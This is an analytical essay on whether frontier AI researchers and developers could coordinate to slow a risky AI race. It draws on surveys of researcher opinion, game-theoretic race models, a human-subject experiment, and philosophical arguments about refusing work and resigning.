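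With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points either way even if the sample is random, so the true share could be below half. The surveys also asked different questions, with AI Impacts asking about the pace of AI development in general and Cybernews about the most powerful models. Opinion may have shifted after a summer of serious incidents, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

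Neither result provides much evidence about the people whose refusals would matter most. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew its list from.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance only if it asks respondents both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked both questions in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people who study natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, then guessed what share of their field agreed, in bands of 20 percentage points. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and 327 people took part, about 5 percent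 of those eligible.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |

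The first row shows the largest error in the survey. Researchers thought that nearly half their field believed in scaling, when about one in six did. A student who doubted that larger models were the answer might have kept quiet in a department full of people who agreed with her. Two thirds of respondents also thought that most work in NLP was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to speak in public, or that other researchers may see vocal critics as less typical than they are.

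The last row is the closest to a norm against a dangerous practice, and its average guess was almost exactly right. If NLP researchers in 2022 held back from condemning careless releases, this evidence suggests it was not because each thought she was alone.

People's guesses about their colleagues' views can be accurate on average even when many individual guesses are far off. When Michael and colleagues asked whether governments should regulate NLP systems, 41 percent of respondents agreed, and the average guess was close to that. But 31 percent guessed that support was below 20 percent. These errors matter because a cascade depends on what each person expects, so overestimates don't cancel out underestimates. A researcher who will speak up only if she believes a third of her field agrees with her will stay silent if she thinks only a tenth does, however many others overestimate the share.

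Respondents also underestimated their colleagues' approval of the field. The share who thought that NLP had been good for the world was 89 percent, more than 15 points higher than respondents guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be too prominent in public debate. Their own sample has similar problems of representation, since 73 percent of respondents were academics, 58 percent were in the United States, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard of the survey. The gap between respondents' opinions and their guesses could partly reflect who answered.

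Publishing such a survey can change what researchers know about one another's views. Michael and colleagues point out that respondents were divided over whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-like abilities) should be a priority, and had guessed that they were. Once the results were public, they could also know that their colleagues knew about the division. The same method would work for a specific practice inside a frontier developer. Staff could say anonymously whether they would refuse to take part if most of their team also refused, and then guess how many colleagues had said yes.

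### People who spoke up in 2026

By September 2026, some current and former employees of the leading AI companies were no longer silent about catastrophic risk. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic, said many of his colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible".

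This testimony comes from people inside the companies, whom the surveys mostly miss, but it is weaker evidence of how many researchers share the fear. Coxon and Turner estimated their colleagues' beliefs from the people they knew, much as the surveyed NLP researchers did, and the survey respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error. People who work on safety also tend to know others who do.

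A researcher can also admit fear without refusing to take part in a practice. Hubinger described the risk from present models as low, so people who share his view can keep working on them without contradicting themselves.

### Other reasons for staying silent

Many researchers may have no private doubts to hide. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate represented their opinions. Asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?", only about 3 percent named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent of respondents to the same survey said AI had more benefits than risks, while 9 percent said the opposite.

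The 3 percent figure can be reconciled with the AI Impacts survey, in which about half the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a comparable disaster. The two questions measure different things, and a person can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. Respondents to AI Impacts showed this pattern too. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of them found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

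The wording of the AI Impacts question may also have affected the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how an earlier edition of the survey framed its extinction question, and reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it misses serious worries that respondents don't rank first.

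In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, so it can't show what researchers thought after the incidents of 2026.

Private gain is another reason for silence. A researcher may believe the warnings, know that her team believes them too, and still stay silent to keep her salary or do the most interesting work of her career. If the gain is large enough, learning what others think won't persuade her to speak up.

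These explanations differ in what a silent researcher would do if she learned that most of her colleagues agreed with the warnings. If she had feared being alone, she would speak. If she disagreed with the warnings or gained too much from the work, she would probably carry on as before. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). After that, nobody at these companies could reasonably fear being the first to raise the subject, so disagreement and private gain became more likely explanations for continued silence about speed in general. Fear of being alone remains a plausible explanation for silence about a particular project, because the signatories had not said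 that any project should stop.

### Promising to refuse if others do

A conditional pledge is a promise to refuse a practice if at least a given number of others refuse too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for staff at frontier developers, who would walk out together once enough of them had signed. Its provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as American developers, because a walkout at only some companies might merely help the others.

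Such a pledge can succeed where a cascade fails. In Granovetter's altered crowd, where nobody has a threshold of 1, a cascade stops after one refusal. But if all 100 researchers told a trusted organiser how many others would have to join them, she would find that everyone's condition would be met if they all refused at once. A pledge therefore lets a group reach the highest stable number of refusals, whereas a cascade stops at the lowest. Signing also carries little risk if the organiser keeps the names secret until enough people have signed. However, a pledge won't attract people who disagree with the warnings or who gain too much from the work.

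The most serious objection is that a pledge that falls short reveals how weak its support is. If the walkout needs 1,000 signatures and gets 150, managers learn that they can ignore the threat, and researchers who had imagined broad support become less willing to refuse. The organiser could hide the total until it reached 1,000, but colleagues would eventually infer from the lack of news that it hadn't. The proposal also includes an indicator to warn signatories when the trigger is near so that they can make plans, which would partly reveal the total.

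*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* claims that each stage of organising a walkout, starting with a two-question survey of researchers, would help even if the walkout never happened. But a pledge to walk out that drew only 150 signatures would encourage researchers who had expected almost nobody to join and discourage those who had expected half the field. An organiser could therefore open the pledge only if the survey showed that researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues would walk out. Even then, the pledge would undercount those willing, since some wouldn't trust the organiser with their names.

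Signing is also easy while the trigger seems remote, and some signatories may back out when it arrives. If exactly seven members of the ten-person team sign and one withdraws, each of the remaining six has only five others with her, one fewer than she needs, and the whole group may give up. The organiser can guard against this by requiring more signatures than anyone's condition does, but may then never get enough.

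## Competition: why agreement may not change conduct

The ten researchers who all wanted to stop a practice could solve their problem by meeting, because each was willing to refuse once six others did. Rival companies could also meet, learn that they would all prefer the practice to end, and still continue it. Continuing puts a company ahead if the others stop and keeps it from falling behind if they don't. In the formula for the tipping point, the private gain from continuing is so large that no share of refusers is enough to make a company stop.

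### The race model

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when a race between AI developers has this effect. Two developers race to complete W steps. In each round, each developer chooses SAFE (following precautions) or UNSAFE (ignoring them). A safe developer pays a small cost and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they share if they finish together. Each round also brings in a little income from the market. A developer that ignores precautions in every round has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out all its gains, and the probability is proportionally lower if it ignores them in only some rounds.

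In a short race the prize is so much larger than the income along the way that this income and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, and they count gains per round, so winning sooner is worth more. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5). Two safe developers finish together and earn about 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish sooner and earn 75 each. If only one is unsafe, it takes the whole prize and earns 150, while its safe rival gets almost nothing. Both the 75 and the 150 are multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster.

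Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 50 is more than 75(1 − p_r), which means a p_r above 0.33. For any speed, this boundary is

p_r = 1 − 1/s.

A second boundary concerns what developers actually do. Han and colleagues imagine 100 developers who race in pairs. From time to time, one compares its average gains with another's and may copy the other's conduct, which is more likely the more the other has earned. Occasionally a developer tries something at random. In the long run, safe conduct prevails if it earns more than unsafe conduct when half of the rivals are safe and half are not. At s = 1.5, this requires 50 + 0 to be more than 150(1 − p_r) + 75(1 − p_r), which means a p_r above 0.78. In general, the boundary is

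p_r = 1 − 1/(3s).

The two boundaries create three zones. Below the first, developers race and are better off than if they had all been safe. Above the second, they mostly follow precautions and are better off for it. Han and colleagues call the zone between the boundaries the dilemma zone, because developers there would all be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

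When p_r = 0.6, two safe developers competing with each other earn 50 each, and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. An unsafe developer competing with a safe one earns 60. If one of 100 safe developers tries ignoring precautions, it earns about 60 while the others earn about 50, and some of them copy it. As unsafe conduct spreads, there are fewer safe rivals left to beat, and everyone ends up earning 30. A developer that then returned to safe conduct alone would earn even less, because a safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one.

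Threatening to retaliate doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues also modeled developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, such a developer falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize.

"Better off" here means only that the developers' average gains are higher. The model doesn't count harm to anyone outside the race, so the lowest zone, which Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, doesn't give the public a reason to accept a 30 percent chance of disaster.

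### Where the race has a tipping point

Han and colleagues treat the dilemma zone as a single case, but their payoffs imply that it contains two. The table shows gains per round at s = 1.5, ignoring the small sums. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one always gets about zero. The last column gives the share of developers who must already be safe before a developer gains more by being safe than by being unsafe.

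| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | none |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | none |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 82% |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 | 43% |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 18% |

Up to a 67 percent chance of disaster, a developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so no committed minority can tip the other developers into safety. Above 67 percent, a developer does best to match its rival, so a tipping point exists. The share of developers who must be safe to reach it falls as the danger rises, and is 50 percent exactly at Han and colleagues' second boundary.

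Even when the chance of disaster is 90 percent, the tipping point is still 18 percent. In a field where everyone is unsafe, the first developer to follow precautions still loses every race. Han and colleagues' result for this zone describes the long run, in which enough developers eventually switch to safety at once through random experiments. In a real field, that could take a long time.

### What warnings can change

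If developers act on the gains they expect, their estimate of the danger determines which zone they are in. Suppose they all believe p_r is 0.3, and new evidence persuades them it is 0.5. They have crossed the first boundary, so they now agree that everyone would be better off with precautions. But none of them changes its conduct, because racing still has a higher expected gain for each developer whatever its rivals do. Each is acting on its stated beliefs, although an observer might call them hypocrites.

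A further rise from 0.6 to 0.7 creates a tipping point at 82 percent, and a rise to 0.9 lowers it to 18 percent. A warning that seems to have failed can therefore still have brought the field close enough to a boundary for the next warning to carry it across. This gives campaigners a reason to keep publishing evidence of danger even when nobody has yet acted on it.

Making precautions faster to follow helps less than one might expect. If ignoring them made a developer only 1 percent faster, the first boundary would fall to about 1 percent, so at almost any level of danger everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions. But the second boundary would fall only to 67 percent, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In this model, the size of the reward for coming first matters more than the time saved.

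Warnings have less effect on developers who copy whoever is doing best. In the model, developers compare average gains that account for disasters. A real company sees only one race, and a rival that ignores precautions looks successful until a disaster happens. Companies that learn only from each other's results would move towards unsafe conduct even in the zone where the model predicts safety.

### More racers and longer races

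Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. With five teams in each race and s = 1.5, Han and colleagues' lower boundary stays at 0.33, but the upper one rises from 0.78 to 0.94. A single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

In a very long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. Losing the first round hardly matters, so retaliation starts to work. With Han and colleagues' figures and no outside monitoring, conditionally safe developers prevail once p_r is above 0.25, although all developers would earn more by being unsafe if it is below 0.5. Between those values the dilemma is reversed, and developers are more cautious than is good for them. Beliefs about how close the prize is can therefore matter as much as beliefs about danger. Companies that think decisive AI systems are two years away have less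 reason to fear retaliation than companies that expect to compete for decades.

### Penalties, rewards and promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to share work with them, but lose some speed themselves. These penalties reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, sometimes even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Where the danger was low, effective penalties also discouraged racing that would have left developers better off.

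Rewards, in which safe developers help one another move faster, avoided this harm but were usually weaker. A developer who accepts help without giving any does better than one who gives it, so helpers remain rare. Their help still lets other safe developers compete better with unsafe ones.

Penalties that apply to everyone are hard to set well if nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models a system in which pairs of developers can promise each other to be safe, and only those who break the promise face penalties. A developer who is willing to promise but finds no partner races like everyone else.

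The figures for p_r = 0.6 show why this can work. Two developers who keep a promise earn 50 each. If either refuses to promise, both race and earn 30 each, so nobody gains by refusing. But a developer who promises and then cheats would earn 60 against a partner who keeps the promise, so the penalty has to remove that advantage. In one of the cases Han and colleagues studied, a penalty slows the cheat from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. If the penalty instead slows both by a full step, the punisher stops moving and the cheat still wins. With penalties this inefficient, some developers in the simulations promised to be safe and then cheated.

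Under such a promise, as with the conditional pledge to walk out, nobody has to act alone. But unlike the pledge, it requires a way to see whether a partner has cheated. The model assumes that punishers notice unsafe conduct after one round. A company can hide how it trains its AI systems for much longer, possibly until the race is over.

### When a few developers have many rivals

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers in networks where each raced against and copied only its neighbours. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, almost nothing changed. In networks where a few developers had far more connections than the rest, the dilemma zone shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

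The payoffs may explain this. A developer with 40 neighbours adds up its gains from 40 races, so its total is large and its neighbours tend to copy it. At p_r = 0.5, an unsafe developer surrounded by safe ones earns 3,000 (40 times 75), but only 1,500 once all its neighbours have copied it. A safe developer whose neighbours have copied it earns a steady 2,000, so at the centre of a network only unsafe conduct loses its advantage by being copied.

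Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers always choose safety, whatever others did, starting with the best connected. In short races in the dilemma zone, these developers moved many of the others towards safety, and the first few had most of the effect. In very long races, committing only the best-connected developer out of about 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population choose safety.

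These results depend on adding up each developer's gains across all its contests. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each total by the developer's number of connections, most of the benefit disappeared. A large company is influential in this model because it takes part in many separate contests, as a firm selling AI products in dozens of markets might. A few frontier developers competing for one prize are probably closer to the race with five teams, where the dilemma zone is wider.

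### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other. A safe round moved the company one step, and an unsafe round moved it one and a half. Unsafe rounds also paid more immediately. Each company earned 1 unit when both were safe and 2 when both were unsafe. When only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its safe rival earned 0.6.

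The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's rounds that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

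Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose UNSAFE about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, to affect how often players chose UNSAFE, but found no such link.

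The figure was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. This difference was statistically significant, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results. The mix of players also differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

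The most striking result, from unplanned analyses, was that players were more likely to choose UNSAFE if their rival had just done so. In the simplest model that included the rival's move, a rival's UNSAFE choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In fuller models, which let the effect vary with the player's own last move and position in the race, the factor was between 1.8 and 1.9 for a player who had just been safe.

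The type of model they had registered in advance gave a weaker estimate, a factor of about 1.3. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, so part of the larger estimate may reflect differences between pairs rather than copying from one round to the next. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these estimates isolates cause and effect.

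The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose UNSAFE than one who was ahead, but the difference was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimates suggested that a player who was behind was slightly less likely to choose UNSAFE.

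The game's payoffs also limit what the experiment can show about agreement and conduct. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, if each company had to choose one course for the whole race, both would be better off safe when the maximum risk was above about 13 percent, and a company would gain by racing against a safe rival when it was below about 52 percent. Between those figures the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played at a risk in that range. At the 60 and 90 percent risks, a company's best strategy was to copy its rival. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a norm breaks down once somebody violates it than about races in which a norm could never have held.

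### Cutting one corner

In the basic model, developers follow precautions in every round, follow them in none, or copy their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han studied a further strategy: be unsafe in the first round, then copy the rival. Against a rival that is always safe, a company using this strategy wins by half a step after a single unsafe round. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent. A company that always follows precautions can therefore be exploited even when being unsafe in every round would very likely cause a setback.

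The model that treats developers as either wholly safe or wholly unsafe may therefore overstate how stable safety is. A norm would have to prevent small breaches as well as flagrant ones, and small breaches are harder for rivals to detect.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's calculations, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90 percent was to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a company that did this lost by half a step, which kept it safe because only winners could suffer a setback. In a real AI race, losing would not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by the winner's system.

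### When the disaster falls on everyone

The 2019 paper by Han and colleagues includes a version in which a disaster also wipes out some or all of the safe rival's gains. In short races, this moves neither boundary, because a safe developer racing against an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose. But the worst outcome in this version is still a gain of zero, and many people who fear AI catastrophe have in mind something far worse for a developer.

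Suppose we change the example so that s is 1.5 and the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, whether one developer is unsafe or both are. If the disaster happens, each developer also loses a further 100 units. Two unsafe developers then expect 40 each, less than the 50 they would each earn if both were safe. But a developer that is unsafe against a safe rival expects 100, so both race. The further loss makes them agree that they should stop, when they would otherwise have been content to race, but it doesn't change what they do.

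If the further loss is 400, an unsafe developer expects only 40 against a safe rival and would rather be safe too. There is now a tipping point at 86 percent, which falls to 32 percent if the loss is 1,000. However large the loss, a developer whose rival is unsafe still does better by racing, because the rival has already created the danger and racing at least offers a share of the prize. Grace's game about building powerful AI has the same structure. These figures also assume that a developer gives the catastrophe its full weight. Even if its staff are terrified, a company that counts only what its shareholders would lose behaves as if the loss were small.

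### Actors who would race whatever others do

Some developers may race no matter how many others are safe, perhaps because they think the danger is imaginary or because a government has ordered them to win. In the example with a further loss of 400, safety is the better choice only if at least 86 percent of developers are safe, so the rest cannot tip if more than 14 percent will always race. With a loss of 1,000, the rest could still tip even if up to 68 percent always race. These figures assume that developers race in random pairs. If all of them compete for one prize, a single developer that always races may be enough to keep the danger in place.

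Whether the others should then race depends on whether an additional racer makes the disaster more likely. Suppose one developer will certainly race, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If a second developer joining would leave the chance at 20 percent, it protects nobody by holding back and does better by racing. If its joining would raise the chance to 30 percent, it should hold back when the further loss is above 525 units.

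Frontier developers who say that none of them can slow down alone are assuming something close to the first case. That case fits a danger that comes from whoever builds a certain system first, since one builder is enough to cause it. The second case fits a danger that comes from haste, because each new competitor gives the leader another reason to skip a test.

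## When one person's refusal matters

Some frontier developers say they can't slow down alone because rival companies would keep going. Their employees can reason the same way about one another. A researcher who thinks a training run is reckless may start it anyway because she expects a colleague would do it if she refused.

### "Someone else will do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined this excuse through the example of a scientist who can have a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. But he points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Written out in full, his argument runs:

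1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. They will do it as well and as soon as I would.
3. So my refusal won't reduce the harm that the work does.
4. Refusing will cost me something and do no other good.
5. I should do whatever has the better results.
6. So I should take the job.

Glover noted that a hired killer could use the same argument, since someone else is always willing to do the work. Most people wouldn't take it seriously from a killer, but Glover thought it was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because "that", accurately described, is taking a job which an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and the results would be no worse if everyone did so. He was also dissatisfied with the scientist whose only reason for refusing is to keep his own hands clean, because other people may be harmed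 as a result.

Glover replied that a refusal often does some other good. The scientist could spend his time on something useful, which the other applicants might not have done. If he takes the job, the other applicants will grumble about the shortage of posts and do nothing to discredit weapons research. If he turns it down on principle, he may slightly lower its standing among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover paid special attention to what he called spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many do it next. When people sell a currency, for instance, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A cascade of refusals is also a spiral.

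He didn't think such effects always settle the matter. Bertrand Russell's refusal might have enormous influence, but hardly anyone would notice if an obscure scientist refused. If that scientist also had a large family and almost no chance of other work, taking the job could be better on balance.

### A small chance of a large effect

A second reply is that most refusals change nothing, but the rare exception can have a large enough effect to make up for this. Shelly Kagan (2011) makes this argument in *Do I Make a Difference?* using the example of a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. The shopper's purchase has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but that order is for 25 birds. On average, then, her purchase leads to one more chicken being raised and killed, just as if the butcher had ordered each bird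 individually.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose a company has 250 researchers, and the number of refusers needed to end a dangerous practice is unknown but equally likely to be any number from 41 to 140. One researcher expects 80 others to refuse. Her refusal is pivotal only if the tipping point is exactly 81, which has a probability of 1/100. If ending the practice would prevent 1,000 units of harm, her refusal prevents 10 units on average. Dividing the benefit equally among all 250 researchers would credit her with only 4 units. Her refusal is very likely to change nothing, but it is still worthwhile if she would lose less than 10 units by refusing.

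Her chance of being pivotal is higher if the 80 have already refused and the group visibly hasn't tipped. That rules out every tipping point up to 80 and leaves 60 possibilities, so her chance is 1 in 60. Seeing 80 refusals fail to tip the group might also make her suspect that the company has no tipping point, because the private gain from the practice is too large. Even if she initially gave this a 50% probability, her chance of being pivotal would still rise from 1 in 200 before anyone refused to 1 in 160 after the 80 refusals.

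With only 10 others refusing, her refusal brings the total to 11, which is too few to tip the group. Whether it is wasted depends on how many others eventually refuse for their own reasons. Kagan makes the corresponding point about the butcher, where a purchase's effect depends on the day's total sales, not the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, none of them made a difference, including the one who bought the fiftieth, but if exactly 75 do, each of them did. Suppose the researcher thinks the number of others who will refuse, before any cascade, is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 209. Her chance of being pivotal is then 1 in 200, and her refusal is worth 5 units on average, still more than an equal share.

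### When the tipping point is far away

Kagan concedes that the argument fails for a shopper who knows the numbers. If she knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, her purchase will not affect the order, and the only remaining objection to it is its influence on other people. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that real people are often in nearly the same position.

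Budolfson imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing this tipping point would have a large effect, but a customer who knows Richard's sales history can be almost certain that her purchase won't be number 18,001. The unsold shirts act as a buffer. Budolfson stresses that a buffer needn't be large to have this effect, provided people can rely on it being there.

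Suppose each of the other 249 researchers in the company of 250 has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest. About 25 will probably refuse, and the chance that at least 40 do is only about 1 in 500. Even then, the researcher's refusal would be pivotal only if the tipping point were exactly one higher than the number of others who refused. Her overall chance of being pivotal falls to about 1 in 50,000, and the value of her refusal falls from 5 units to about 0.02.

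That calculation assumes the others decide independently. An accident, a leaked document or a rumour could change many minds at once, which makes the final number much harder to predict and raises the chance that it falls near the tipping point. Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest when a field is calm and people's conduct is predictable.

A large gap is also a problem for a whole campaign. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies to Budolfson that buffers are as much a problem for a group of willing people acting together as for any one of them. If only 20 researchers at the company could be persuaded, the practice would continue even if all 20 refused, so they would need a different plan. If 60 could be persuaded, each refusal would still have no effect alone, but together they would have a 20 percent chance of tipping the group, so the researchers would need to coordinate.

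The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that probabilities can carry this much moral weight. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her objection that people in such cases have either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny one. In 2017 she proposed that a person can help bring something about without being pivotal. If 100 people refuse and the tipping point turns out to be 60, the group would have tipped without any one of them, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody helped. On her account, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. The eleventh refuser's act meets this condition if success is still possible.

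This gives the eleventh refuser a reason to act, but it doesn't show how much she should give up. Fairness may give her another reason. Glover contrasts a voter who stays at home, which doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, with a man who stops helping to push a car uphill, which makes the others push harder. Refusing to do a job is more like pushing the car. A manager can dismiss two people more easily than twelve, so a researcher who agrees with the refusers but keeps working makes them easier to dismiss.

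The expected-value argument therefore holds for someone who can't tell how near the tipping point is. If she knows it is far away, the argument gives her very little reason to refuse, unless her refusal changes what other people do.

### What a refusal can change

A refusal removes labour even if nobody hears about it. How much this matters depends on how hard the person is to replace. Suppose a team of ten has a year's work to do, and one member's post stays empty for three months after she refuses. If the others can do her work, the project finishes about nine days late. If nobody else knows how to do it, the delay could be three months. Where specialists are scarce, hiring her replacement also takes one from another project, which is good if that project was equally reckless and bad if it was safety research.

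Refusing can also inform people. A researcher inside a company has seen test results and plans that outsiders haven't, and if she gives up her salary over them, others have some reason to think she is sincere. Her refusal informs them only if they hear her reasons and believe she was in a position to know. The standing that matters here is access to the facts, and a junior engineer may have more of it than a celebrated professor.

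A well-known person can make refusal respectable. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". In the earlier payoff formula, this raises the value of refusing alongside others and so lowers thresholds. This can have a far larger effect than adding one person to the count of refusers, because it reaches everybody, and even a small fall in the average threshold can tip a large group. But the effect depends heavily on publicity and standing, and few researchers have enough of either.

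Finally, a refusal may bring the next person to her threshold, even if the person refusing isn't well known and nobody else sees it. As in Granovetter's crowd, a junior researcher whose teammate is waiting for one more refusal can start a cascade that a distinguished outsider couldn't.

The same decision can strengthen some of these effects and weaken others. Someone who resigns publicly may inform thousands of people and make refusal more respectable, but her team no longer includes someone who refuses. Someone who declines a project and stays at the company remains visible to her colleagues, although the public may never hear of her refusal. A researcher who leaves quietly for "new opportunities" withdraws her labour but has almost none of the other effects.

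### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about catastrophic risk from AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. When he explained the decision, he put the probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also thought that the benefits didn't justify the risk and that a wiser world would not allow any company to proceed. The only viable justification for trying, in his view, was that someone else would do it anyway.

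He still thought working there might be the best way for him to help. Frontier companies can study the most capable models, demonstrate careful practice, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits probably outweighed its contribution to the race, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, if her own work has the opposite effect.

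Carlsmith considered the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and that Anthropic should therefore act as it wants every developer to act. He replied that some current and potential developers appear determined to race whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This answers the claim that a company should stop because all of them should, but leaves open whether the company's own participation makes a disaster more likely.

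A related argument is that if the most careful people leave, less careful people will make the decisions. Suppose nine people vote on whether to begin a risky training run, and five are against it. One of the five resigns in protest, and the company replaces her with someone who is in favour. Her resignation has caused the run she opposed to go ahead, by five votes to four. The same selection can happen between companies if careful researchers avoid frontier AI development and leave it to people who see no danger.

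This is the most serious objection to resigning, but it holds only if the careful insider is also pivotal, which people who stay can easily overlook. If eight of the nine favour the run, her vote changes nothing, and she is like Budolfson's customer, who knows that the threshold is far away. Carlsmith himself was wary of counting on Anthropic to act well when doing so would cripple it commercially. An employee who stays to influence such a decision may be outvoted.

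Staying also affects other people's choices. Colleagues see one more respected person doing the work, and outsiders may take that person's presence as evidence that the company is safe. Carlsmith acknowledged this and published his reservations partly to correct that impression. Few employees do so, and those who say nothing add to the apparent consensus.

Someone who joins intending to refuse later may no longer be willing to when the time comes. Carlsmith named several pressures: colleagues who share a view, limits on what one can say publicly, and shares that lose value if the company chooses caution. He planned to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider later. Glover described a related danger for the scientist who takes a weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. He warned that a person who has to pretend at work every day may find it hard to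 keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

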